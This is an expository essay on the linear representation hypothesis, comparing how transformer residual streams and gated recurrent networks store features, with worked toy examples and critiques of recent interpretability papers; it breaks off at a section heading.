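# How architecture and training push neural networks toward or away from linear representations

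## What a linear representation is, and how transformers and gated recurrent networks store information

Each layer of a neural network transforms its input into a list of numbers called an activation vector, which in a language model has hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. A single entry rarely matches anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for features, which are variables that the activations represent, such as "the text is in French" or "the second token is b" (a token is a word or a piece of one). The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions in the space of activation vectors.

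The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that vectors for single words obey a rough arithmetic, in which king − man + woman comes out close to queen. The pattern was inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. The survey also counts 612 papers that mention the hypothesis by name, 447 of them from 2025. A large share of these assume the hypothesis in order to justify a method, though exactly what they assume varies from paper to paper.

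### Adding features and reading them back

Take an activation vector with only two entries, and two features: the text is about a cat, and the text is happy. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this pair as their illustration. Some made-up numbers help. Let "cat" contribute the vector (1, 0) and "happy" the vector (1, 1). A text about a happy cat then has the activation (2, 1), and a text with neither feature has (0, 0). This is a linear representation: each feature adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the feature's value. For a text ℓ and m features with values z₁ to zₘ,

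f(ℓ) = z₁(ℓ)a₁ + z₂(ℓ)a₂ + … + zₘ(ℓ)aₘ

where aᵢ is the representation vector of feature i. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) puts the hypothesis in the same terms, as a weighted sum of feature vectors. The features themselves can be as complicated a function of the text as one likes. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear.

Getting the values back out is a separate matter. Multiply the activation entry by entry with (1, −1) and add up, and the result is 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy vector, so this second vector reads off "cat" exactly. For "happy", (0, 1) does the job. The cat feature's own vector would be a poor reader: it gives 2 for the happy cat and 1 for a happy text with no cat in it. That error is interference. Garg and colleagues call a feature linearly accessible if some probe vector bᵢ satisfies

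|bᵢ · f(ℓ) − zᵢ(ℓ)| < ε

for every text in the relevant set. So the representation vectors need not be at right angles to one another. Each probe vector has to be nearly at right angles to the *other* features' representation vectors, which is a weaker demand.

Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility, although *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made the hypothesis popular, presents the second as following from the first. If we add a third feature, "French", with the vector (0, 1), to the example, no linear probe can pick out French and ignore the other two, because the only vector at right angles to both (1, 0) and (1, 1) is zero. If only one of the three features is ever active at a time, a nonlinear rule can still recover all the information by checking which of three rays the activation lies on. Storing more features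 than there are dimensions is called superposition. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions required grows roughly with the square of the number of simultaneously active features when the decoder must be linear, and roughly in proportion to that number when it may be nonlinear.

A variable can also be linearly decodable without being linearly represented. Suppose a network stores a single variable z as the vector (z, z²). The first entry gives z exactly, but the activations lie on a curve, and doubling z does not double the vector. One could count z² as a second feature, which would make the representation linear. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

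In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99% at the fourth layer. Lee and colleagues cite this case as a warning, because the first result alone would have looked like evidence of a nonlinear representation.

### Some features, or all of them

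Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent *some* features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent *all* the features they use this way. Most of the evidence researchers cite concerns the weak version, but most methods in interpretability (the study of what networks compute internally) would be safe to apply everywhere only if something close to the strong version were true.

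In principle, one solid counterexample would refute the strong version. In the comments under the essay, Smith says that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of directions with specific functions would count, and adds that people often rescue the hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature. A few clear cases are enough to establish the weak version, but no counterexample can refute it, because it claims only that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues propose replacing both versions with narrower claims that can be refuted, each about one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs.

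### Circles and sizes

A direction is one-dimensional, and some variables do not fit on a line. Weekdays repeat. A network might put the seven days at equal distances around a circle, with day k at

cos(2πk/7)·u + sin(2πk/7)·v

for two fixed vectors u and v, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, report circles of this kind in two pretrained language models. To keep just any pair of features from counting as a plane, they require that no rotation and shift can split the feature into independent parts (as latitude and longitude might split) or into parts that never occur together (as breeds of dog might).

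Despite that title, Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is linear in one sense, since it lies in a two-dimensional subspace. Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this is the sense that matters. His two conditions are that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to scaling. A circle can meet both, because its component in the plane adds to the rest of the activation, and a weaker "Tuesday" lies in the same direction but closer to the origin. A linear probe can also pick out a day, although neighbouring days score fairly high too. They are about 51 degrees apart, so a probe along the Tuesday direction gives 1 for Tuesday and about 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and a threshold between those values separates Tuesday from the other days.

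A magnitude code is a different case. Here the size of a vector, and not only its direction, tells which variable it belongs to. Suppose a network must remember two tokens, each either b or c. It stores b as (1, 0) and c as (0, 1), and it writes the first token at full size and the second at one tenth. The four possible sequences become:

| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| b, b | (1.1, 0) |
| b, c | (1, 0.1) |
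| c, b | (0.1, 1) |
| c, c | (0, 1.1) |

The four points lie on a straight line in the order of the table, and the second token alternates b, c, b, c along it, so no linear function with a threshold can separate the b's from the c's. A two-step procedure can still recover the second token. It identifies the first token from the larger entry, then subtracts that token's vector, which leaves a small copy of the second token's vector. The second position also has no subspace of its own, because both positions use the whole plane.

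Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found codes of this type in small recurrent networks, named them onion representations, and presented them as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Whether the toy version counts as linear depends on the definition. It meets the first equation's definition of linear representation, because it is a sum in which "the second token is b" always adds (0.1, 0). But it fails linear accessibility, and it also fails Olah's condition on scaling, because a longer vector along the b direction means a different position rather than a more intense "second token is b".

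### The transformer block and the GRU

The two architectures that matter most here store information in different ways. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one activation vector for every token position, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. One block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Leaving out biases and a constant divisor in the attention scores, an attention head computes

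head(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and the sum runs over the current position i and those before it. The weights Aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. They come from applying the softmax function to scores (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ), which compare the two positions. The block then makes two additions:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + (the outputs of all heads at position i)

x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + W_out φ(W_in x′ᵢ)

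Here φ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. After the last block, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

Every component reads from the residual stream through a matrix multiplication, which is linear, and applies its nonlinear steps afterwards. The exception is layer normalisation, which most transformers apply before each read. It rescales the vector by the vector's overall size, a nonlinear step, and Elhage and colleagues fold its other operations into the neighbouring matrices. They describe the stream as having a "deeply linear structure", and what a layer adds to it stays there until another layer cancels it. This linearity concerns how layers' outputs combine, and the equations don't determine whether each output consists of one fixed vector per feature. Many neurons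 also write to the same stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions.

A recurrent network has no such row of vectors to look back on. It takes the tokens in order and folds each one into a single state h, and whatever it will need later has to survive there. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced, controls this with gates. For an input vector xₜ and the previous state hₜ₋₁:

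zₜ = σ(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

rₜ = σ(W_r xₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)

uₜ = tanh(W_h xₜ + U_h(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b_h)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

The function σ squeezes each entry into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate r sets how much of the old state enters the candidate u, and the update gate z sets how much of the candidate replaces the old state. With z at 0.1 in some coordinate, the network keeps nine tenths of the old value there and writes one tenth of the new one. (Two points of notation can confuse a reader of the original papers. Cho and colleagues swap the roles of z and 1 − z in the last line. Csordás and colleagues print hₜ where hₜ₋₁ belongs in the first three lines, presumably a slip, since the state would then have to exist before the network had computed it.)

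Gates give a GRU an obvious way to store the same vector at different magnitudes. A transformer's equations also allow such a magnitude code, because attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply vectors. But a GRU's gate shrinks each coordinate of the existing state, while a transformer block adds its output to the residual stream without rescaling what is already there.

### Probes and interventions

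Researchers have two main ways to test what an activation encodes. A probe is a small model trained to predict a feature from the activation. If a linear probe does well on fresh inputs, the feature is linearly accessible at that layer, though the activation need not be a sum of feature vectors, as the curve (z, z²) shows. An intervention changes the activation and then continues the network's computation. In one common design, researchers run the network on two sequences, copy the part that supposedly holds the second token from one activation into the other, and check whether the output now has the new second token and is otherwise unchanged. Interventions are the stronger test because their result depends on how the network itself uses the activation. A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates showing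 that an activation contains information with showing that the network uses it. A failed intervention doesn't prove that the feature is absent, because it may be there in a form that nobody thought to edit.

### What is in dispute

Researchers still don't know why linear codes are so common, and Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem. The architecture may favour them. Matrix multiplications make up most of a network's computation, and a neuron can respond to a direction in a single step, whereas a nonlinear code may take several layers to decode. Elhage and colleagues (2022) call linear codes the natural format for networks for these reasons, though they present the inefficiency of the alternatives as an intuition. The training objective may also contribute. There are proofs that next-token prediction favours linear structure, but they cover only the last layer, and experiments tend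 to find the clearest linearity in the middle layers. The data may matter as well. Merullo and colleagues found linear encodings for relations whose terms often appear together in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Another possibility is that linearity depends on the number of available dimensions, with networks giving each variable its own subspace when they have dimensions to spare and packing variables together when they do not.

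These explanations can all be partly right, but they predict different things. If the additive stream causes linearity, a gated network with the same size, data and objective should be somewhat less linear. If the objective or the data causes it, changing the architecture should matter little. If linearity depends on having enough dimensions, widening a network on a fixed task should be enough to change how it encodes information. Csordás and colleagues saw something like this last pattern in their GRUs, where the widest networks had a separate linear subspace for each position and the narrowest did not. The cell and the task were the same throughout, so gates evidently permit a magnitude code without forcing one.

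## The argument that a transformer's linear reads force linear features, and the case against it

The most direct explanation of linear codes is the architecture. Each transformer layer reads the residual stream through a matrix, and a matrix can only extract linear functions of a vector. According to this argument, any information that one layer passes to another must therefore be in linear form. Setting normalisation aside for now, the premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the result of most reads goes through a nonlinear step before it affects anything.

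### What happens after each read

| Matrices | Linear step | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | W_Q xᵢ and W_K xⱼ | The head multiplies the two into a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights |
| Value and output | W_O W_V xⱼ | The head adds these up over positions, using the attention weights |
| First MLP matrix | W_in xᵢ | The activation function acts on each entry |
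| Unembedding | One score per token | Softmax turns the scores into probabilities |

The attention score is linear in each of its two vectors when the other is fixed, but it is quadratic when a position attends to itself. Suppose the second token of a two-token text has a number z in its residual stream. A head can multiply z by itself to give that token's own position a score of z², while giving the first position a constant score of 1. The head then puts more than half its weight on the second position exactly when |z| exceeds 1, a distinction that no linear function of z can make.

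The value and output matrices are closer to what the argument needs. For fixed attention weights, a head's output is a linear function of the stream. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, spell out what this means for a feature that is already a direction d. If position j holds αⱼd plus other material, the head writes

(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼαⱼ) · W_O W_V d

so attention changes how much of the feature arrives, while W_O W_V turns its direction in the same way every time. The weights Aᵢⱼ themselves depend on the stream, though, so the head as a whole is not linear. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes attention as locally linear, meaning that small changes to the input have roughly proportional effects, and contrasts it with the MLP in this respect. Local linearity is a weak property. Any smooth function has it, including an MLP with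 the smooth activation function GeLU.

The unembedding is a different matter, because only the softmax follows it, and the softmax keeps the scores in order. If tokens a and b have the unembedding vectors u_a and u_b, and h is the last activation (after any final normalisation), then

log(p_a / p_b) = (u_a − u_b) · h

Suppose a model has to answer "yes" if |z| exceeds 1 and "no" otherwise. A linear function of its last activation must then separate the two cases, however earlier layers stored z. The architecture requires this linear separation only at the last layer, and only for distinctions that affect the next token. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) suggests that making these distinctions takes far less information than the residual stream carries.

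### Where the argument comes from

The emphasis on linear reads and writes goes back to the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues. They found the transformer's stream unusual even compared with ResNets, image networks that also keep a running sum but apply nonlinear functions to it. Because nothing nonlinear acts on a transformer's stream itself, multiplying a later layer's input matrix by an earlier layer's output matrix gives "virtual weights", which describe how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, even with many layers in between. The framework's worked examples are attention-only transformers with at most two layers. Elhage and colleagues had made the least progress on MLPs, and they say that the activation function prevents them from multiplying through an MLP as they do through attention.

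That framing is still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses it and calls the treatment of normalisation an approximation.

The 2021 framework describes how layers communicate and doesn't include the claim that every feature must be a direction. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues extended the argument to features, giving two reasons to expect linear codes besides the single-step read mentioned in the previous section. First, a neuron that matches its input against a template fires more strongly the better the match, so simple computations naturally produce graded directions. Second, networks built from linear maps may generalise what they learn about a direction to inputs far from their training examples. These reasons suggest that linear codes would be useful and take little computation, but they don't prove that a transformer must use them.

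### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

Saurez and colleagues do claim a proof. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a value to each context, where a context is a text and a position in it. A feature is *communicable* if it meets two conditions. Two different contexts must share a value, which excludes very little. And the value must be linearly decodable, which for the unembedding W_U and the activation h(c) means that there is a vector φ with

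φ · (W_U h(c)) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where g is some function from feature values to numbers. (Presumably g has to give different values different numbers. As written, φ = 0 and g = 0 would make every feature communicable.)

The theorem is that each communicable feature has a subspace, the same in all contexts, that contains the part of the activation relevant to that feature. To prove it, let w = W_Uᵀφ, so that w · h(c) = g(f(c)). If two contexts have the same feature value, w · h(c) is the same for both, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Each activation can be split into a part h_f(c) that accounts for the value of w · h(c) and a remainder perpendicular to w. The subspace is the span of the parts h_f(c) across all contexts.

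Saurez and colleagues say that this split is unique, but it is unique only if h_f(c) has to lie along w. Otherwise, one could move any vector orthogonal to w from the remainder into h_f(c), and the stated conditions would still hold. If h_f(c) does lie along w, the subspace is the line through w, and the theorem's conclusion, that some direction reads off the feature in every context, is already assumed in the definition.

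The theorem also doesn't establish linear representation in the full sense. The curve (z, z²) from the previous section satisfies the definition, because z is linearly accessible in it, but it isn't a linear representation. Garg and colleagues complain that researchers often treat linear accessibility and linear representation as equivalent.

The theorem supports the linear representation hypothesis only with the further premise that a transformer can use only communicable features. The unembedding supports this premise for features that affect the output directly, but the other linear interface that Saurez and colleagues list, the product W_O W_V, does not. A head that attends to a single position can copy a curve or a magnitude code to another position as faithfully as it copies a direction, and an MLP there can decode it.

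They also argue that with about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, the tokens cannot all have directions of their own, so the best arrangement is to build their unembedding vectors out of shared feature directions. But the proof compares this arrangement only with one that gives every token its own direction, which would need 50,000 dimensions. Ruling out that impossible alternative doesn't show that shared feature directions are optimal. Like the first argument, this one is also only about the last layer.

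### Reading a nonlinear feature through an MLP

Saurez and colleagues concede that the theorem may not apply to features that work through nonlinear gating, such as the routing done by the query and key matrices. An MLP with just two neurons provides another exception.

Let the stream hold a number x, and suppose the network needs to know whether |x| exceeds 1. The value of a linear function at 0 is halfway between its values at −2 and 2, so it cannot be above a threshold at both of those points and below it at 0. Now take two neurons with the activation function ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and add their outputs:

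ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

This gives 2 + 0 for x = 3, 0 + 2 for x = −3, and 0 + 0 for x = 0.5. The sum is positive exactly when |x| exceeds 1. Both neurons read the stream linearly, but together they detect this condition, which is not linearly accessible in the stream. The MLP can then write the result back along a new direction, where any later layer can read it linearly.

A defender of the argument can reply that the stream stored x, which is a linear feature, and that "|x| exceeds 1" was not a feature until the MLP computed it. That seems reasonable if x is just a number. But suppose an earlier layer passes on a yes-or-no variable s by writing x as 0 for "no" and either 2 or −2 for "yes", with the sign depending on something unrelated. Then s is the variable that the network stores and uses, and a linear probe on x would not find it.

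So a single neuron can't use such a code in one step, as Elhage and colleagues said in 2022, but a single layer can. The argument still holds as a point about how many neurons are needed. If the stream stores ten yes-or-no features linearly, one neuron with ten positive weights and a threshold can detect that all ten are present. If all ten use the code with 0, 2 and −2, the same method needs a neuron for every pattern of signs, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 neurons, unless an earlier layer converts the features first. This is a strong reason to expect training to favor linear codes where many features have to act in combination, but a much weaker one for a variable that one MLP decodes once. Saurez and colleagues themselves found that a small transformer with an MLP in place of the unembedding sometimes solved its task without linear structure.

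### The token-alignment test

The same paper derives a prediction for pretrained models, the "self-reference property". If the concept France has a fixed direction, running the token "France" through the model should produce that direction, and so should running texts that only allude to France. The derivation assumes that the feature is one-dimensional and that the token expresses little besides that feature.

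To test this, Saurez and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B, an open language model from Meta, prompts that describe something without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". For each attention head, they compared the vector for the name of a class with the average vector of the prompts describing that class, and with the averages for other classes. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted the heads in which the name was more similar to its own class than to the others.

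The figure gives 97.6% of heads for animals, 91.5% for countries, 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters. The text reports a range of 89.6% to 98.6%, but this excludes the result for cartoon characters, and none of the four datasets reaches 98.6%.

The caption and the text also describe different counts. The caption compares a name's similarity to its own class with its *mean* similarity to the other classes, while the text uses the stricter condition that the name aligns better with its own class than with *any* other. A name with a similarity of 0.5 to its own class and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 to three others would pass the caption's test, because the mean of the others is 0.4, but fail the text's.

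Even the lowest figure is far above the roughly 50% expected if names and descriptions were unrelated, so the two do correspond. But the self-reference property predicts that the vectors are nearly proportional, and the test only checks whether one similarity is larger than another, by any margin.

The classification results are more informative. Saurez and colleagues subtracted the average over all classes from each name's vector, then matched each prompt to the closest of the resulting directions. In LLaMA3-8B, the best single head got 84% right on six classes of animal and 52% on six emotions. In GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, the best head was within five percentage points of chance on four of the eight tasks. On emotions, one of those four, it got 17% right, although the same model reached 50% when the researchers scored the emotion words by their output probabilities. GPT-2 Small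 has the same kinds of linear interface as LLaMA3-8B, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps size or training.

### An additive stream is not a linear network

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, computer scientist John Hewitt challenges an earlier step in the argument by asking what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. The stream is a running sum, so it is linear in the layers' contributions, each with a weight of 1, but those contributions depend on one another nonlinearly.

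Consider a steering vector, which is a vector v that researchers add to the stream at some layer in order to change the model's behaviour. If the stream were linear in a useful sense, one could predict a later activation by adding v, or some simple function of v, to its old value. What happens is

new activation = old activation + v + changes in what the later layers add

and the last term has no simple form. Take a later neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) where x is 0. If v raises x by 0.5, the neuron's output doesn't change at all, and if v raises x by 2, the output goes up by 1. Hewitt puts most of the trouble down to the MLPs and the normalisation, and some of it to attention, which brings in information from other positions.

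He then observes that a network with no residual connections would be "linear" in the same sense, because its current activation is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. If that kind of linearity justified an assumption about transformers, it would justify the same assumption about every feedforward network.

This seems right as a criticism of the word "linear". But in a transformer, v remains a term in the sum at every later layer, whereas without residual connections it is passed on only in whatever form the next layer gives it. The additive stream therefore lets a feature's vector keep its form from layer to layer, whether or not the feature was linear to begin with.

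Hewitt also rejects the argument from linear reads, saying that starting with a matrix multiplication does not make a function any more linear. He also denies that MLPs write linearly, arguing that their output is normalised before it is added to the residual stream. Where normalisation happens depends on the model. In the block described in the previous section, it comes before the read, and what the MLP writes is a linear function of its neurons' activations, though not of the stream.

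He says explicitly that his note is not about the linear representation hypothesis, and he accepts that the log-probabilities have a linear form in the last layer. He also thinks residual connections very likely make it easier to learn functions that use the adding of information across layers, which may be why adding vectors works as well as it does. On this view, the architecture influences what gradient descent finds but doesn't guarantee it. Nor does it guarantee that the logit lens works, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer to see which token the model would predict at that point. The logit lens may work, but the researcher has to show that it does.

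### What normalisation removes

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Only the division is nonlinear. A common variant, RMS normalisation, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

The division matters a great deal to any code that depends on size. Leave the subtraction aside and consider the activations (1, 1) and (10, 10). After normalisation they are identical, so a layer that reads the stream cannot tell them apart, and a variable stored purely as the overall length of the stream is invisible to it. (The length still has an indirect effect. The stream itself keeps its size, and a later layer's output changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's.)

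*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* concludes that a transformer must express variation mainly through direction and not magnitude. That holds for the whole activation vector. It would be a mistake to infer that transformers can't use magnitude codes, since these depend on the *relative* size of the parts. The earlier example stored two tokens, the first at full size and the second at one tenth, which gave four possible activations. Dividing each by its length gives:

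| Sequence | Activation | After division by length |
|---|---|---|
| b, b | (1.1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b, c | (1, 0.1) | (0.995, 0.0995) |
| c, b | (0.1, 1) | (0.0995, 0.995) |
| c, c | (0, 1.1) | (0, 1) |

After normalisation, the four points are still distinct and lie on an arc of a circle, with the second token alternating b, c, b, c along it. A straight line separating the b's from the c's would have to cross the arc three times, but a line can cross a circle at most twice, so the code is still nonlinear.

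Even overall size is readable if the activation has a constant entry to compare it with. For example, if the third entry is always 1, the activations (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 1) still differ after normalisation.

Normalisation also changes linear codes. Saurez and colleagues show that if an activation contains αd, the normalised activation contains (α/σ)d′, where d′ is a fixed direction that depends only on d and the learned scale. (The exception is a d whose entries are all equal, which the subtraction removes.) The direction is therefore the same in every context, but the coefficient depends on everything else in the stream through σ. A coefficient of 2 where σ is 4 becomes smaller than a coefficient of 1 where σ is 1. This is a problem for the theorem because its definition requires an exact reading in every context, and a feature that meets this requirement before normalisation may no longer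 meet it afterwards.

### Rotating the stream

Because layers read from and write to the stream linearly, one can rotate the whole stream without changing what the model does, as Elhage and colleagues also noted in 2021. For a rotation R, we replace every output matrix W_out with R W_out and every input matrix W_in with W_in Rᵀ, and treat the embedding and unembedding in the same way. The stream x becomes Rx, and each layer computes W_in Rᵀ R x, which equals W_in x. Rotation preserves lengths, so it doesn't affect the division in the normalisation step, provided the other parts of that step have been folded into the matrices.

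The architecture therefore gives no special status to the stream's individual entries, so we shouldn't expect a single entry to stand for a feature. The neurons inside an MLP are different, because the activation function acts on them one by one. But the symmetry isn't evidence for or against linear features, since rotating either a linear code or a magnitude code gives another code of the same kind.

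What it does affect is which claims about directions make sense. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, start from the idea that if two settings of the weights compute the same function, a claim about the model has to come out the same for both. Otherwise it is a claim about one particular set of weights. They go on to argue that the linear representation hypothesis is really a family of claims, which differ in what changes of coordinates they can withstand:

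- Any invertible linear map preserves the dimension of a subspace and the fact that a feature is linearly decodable.
- Angles and cosine similarities survive only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.
- Lengths and distances do not survive scaling.

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change cosine similarities, but a head's queries and keys can be transformed in ways that do. We can multiply the head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key matrix without changing any attention score. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If we multiply the second entry of every key by 10 and divide the second entry of every query by 10, the scores stay the same, but the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their similarity falls to 0.10. Rotary position encoding, a common way to give a model each token's position, reduces this freedom, but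 Yao and colleagues show that enough of it remains to change the cosines.

They also object to treating a probe vector and a representation vector as the same kind of thing. If a linear map A transforms the activations, a representation vector v becomes Av, while a probe vector w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A applied to w) to keep giving the same readings. The two rules agree when A is a rotation, but generally not otherwise. So when researchers train a probe and add its weights to the stream as a steering vector, they assume a geometry that the hypothesis doesn't supply.

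One could answer that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model people use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs before anyone generalises from it. The architecture treats all rotations of the residual stream alike, but trained models depart from this symmetry. Anthropic researchers report in *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* that individual entries of the stream are special in practice. They confidently rule out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the cause, and provisionally blame the optimiser, Adam, which scales its updates separately for each dimension and so does not treat all rotations alike.

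## How gates let a recurrent network store information by magnitude

A GRU's gates multiply each coordinate of its state by a separate number, so the GRU cannot absorb a rotation of its state into the surrounding matrices, as a transformer can with its residual stream. The gates also control how much of each past token remains in the state. Because the GRU has only one state for the whole sequence, the magnitude of what remains from each token can carry information.

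### The state as a weighted sum

The update hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ mixes the old state with a new candidate vector uₜ. Starting from a state of zero and applying it three times gives

h₃ = z₁ ⊙ (1 − z₂) ⊙ (1 − z₃) ⊙ u₁ + z₂ ⊙ (1 − z₃) ⊙ u₂ + z₃ ⊙ u₃

and in general, after L tokens,

h_L = Σⱼ wⱼ ⊙ uⱼ, where wⱼ = zⱼ ⊙ (1 − zⱼ₊₁) ⊙ … ⊙ (1 − z_L)

The network multiplies each candidate by the gate value at its own step, then by one minus the gate value at every later step. Suppose the gates in one coordinate are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The first candidate then has a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, the second 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the third 0.1. These add up to 0.874, and the initial state has the remaining weight of 0.126, so the final state is a weighted average of the initial state and the candidates.

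Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, derived the same kind of sum for the LSTM, an older gated network. They note that the weight on a given token can only shrink as more tokens arrive, and they infer a bias towards nearby words. In the example, however, the oldest token has the largest weight because the gates close quickly. For the weights to fall from each token to the next, each gate must satisfy zⱼ₊₁ < zⱼ/(1 + zⱼ), so a gate of 0.8 must be followed by one below about 0.44. A constant gate of 0.6 produces the opposite order, with weights 0.096, 0.24 and 0.6.

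The sum is exact, but the same token can contribute different vectors in different contexts, because the candidate uₜ also depends on the previous state. Levy and colleagues replaced the LSTM's candidate with a linear function of the current word alone. On a standard language modelling test, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell from 83.9 to 80.5. When they instead removed the gates and kept the context-dependent candidate, it rose to 140.9. Machine translation showed a similar pattern. So a gated sum of context-independent vectors was enough on these tasks. That makes it a reasonable starting point for understanding the GRU too, although they didn't run the ablation on GRUs.

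### Closing together or one at a time

Each coordinate of the state, or channel, has its own sequence of gate values. Two patterns of closing lead to very different codes. (A real gate never quite reaches 0 or 1, but it can come close.)

| Gates at tokens 1, 2, 3 | Weights on tokens 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.504, 0.27, 0.10 |

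A network whose channels follow the first three rows stores each position's token separately. While a channel's gate is open, each new token overwrites the last, and when the gate closes, the channel keeps the last token it received. With several channels of each kind, each position has its own subspace, which a linear probe can read.

If all the channels follow the last row, every position uses every channel and only the scale differs, which is the magnitude code. Csordás and colleagues saw the gates close sharply and at different times in a GRU with 1,024 channels, but gradually and simultaneously in one with 64.

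It would be easy to conclude that gradual decay is what makes a code nonlinear, but the important thing is that the channels decay *alike*. Orvieto, De and colleagues (2023), in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections*, studied recurrent networks in which each channel simply multiplies its old value by a fixed rate and adds the new input. Take two channels with rates 0.5 and 0.9, and two numbers u₁ and u₂ arriving in turn. The state is

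(0.5u₁ + u₂, 0.9u₁ + u₂)

Subtracting the first entry from the second leaves 0.4u₁, so a linear function recovers u₁ and then u₂ exactly. Orvieto and colleagues prove that this works for any sequence of numbers if the rates are all different and there are at least as many channels as numbers.

Recovery is sensitive to errors when the rates are close. With rates of 0.89 and 0.90, the difference is only 0.01u₁, and dividing by 0.01 magnifies any error in the state a hundredfold. For real-valued rates, this sensitivity grows exponentially with the number of channels. Complex rates, which rotate a value as well as shrinking it, can avoid the problem, but a GRU's gates are real numbers.

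Orvieto and colleagues also trained such networks to reconstruct images from their final state after reading the pixels one by one. With 1,024 channels, matching the number of pixels per image in the larger datasets, a linear decoder did best, while networks with small states needed a nonlinear one. This resembles the effect of width in the GRUs, but images are highly compressible, so the small networks may have relied on regularities in the images rather than anything like a magnitude code.

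### Why the coordinate axes are special

A gate can keep the first coordinate of a state and erase the second. Suppose a network wants to do the same with diagonal directions, keeping the part of the state along (1, 1) and erasing the part along (1, −1). The new state would have to be

((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ + h₂)/2)

Each new entry mixes both old ones, which entry-by-entry multiplication can't do. The candidate can mix entries, but it passes them through a tanh, which compresses large values. So if a GRU has to preserve some information exactly while overwriting the rest, it helps to store the two in different entries of its state. Reordering these entries or flipping their signs doesn't change what the GRU computes if the weights are adjusted to match, but rotating them generally does, even with adjusted weights.

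Gates distinguish the channel axes from other directions most when channels close at different times. If every gate has the same value g, gating multiplies the whole state by g, so rotating the state before or after gating gives the same result. The gates then give the axes no special role, although the tanh still does. There is therefore less reason to expect a magnitude code to line up with individual channels than to expect this of a code with a separate subspace for each position.

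In recurrences without gates, the choice of axes can be arbitrary. Orvieto and colleagues point out that almost any fixed matrix A in the update hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ becomes diagonal after a change of coordinates, which the neighbouring matrices can absorb. When the multipliers vary from token to token, the same change of coordinates has to work for all of them. For coordinate-wise gates, the natural choice is the original axes.

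### The toy onion model

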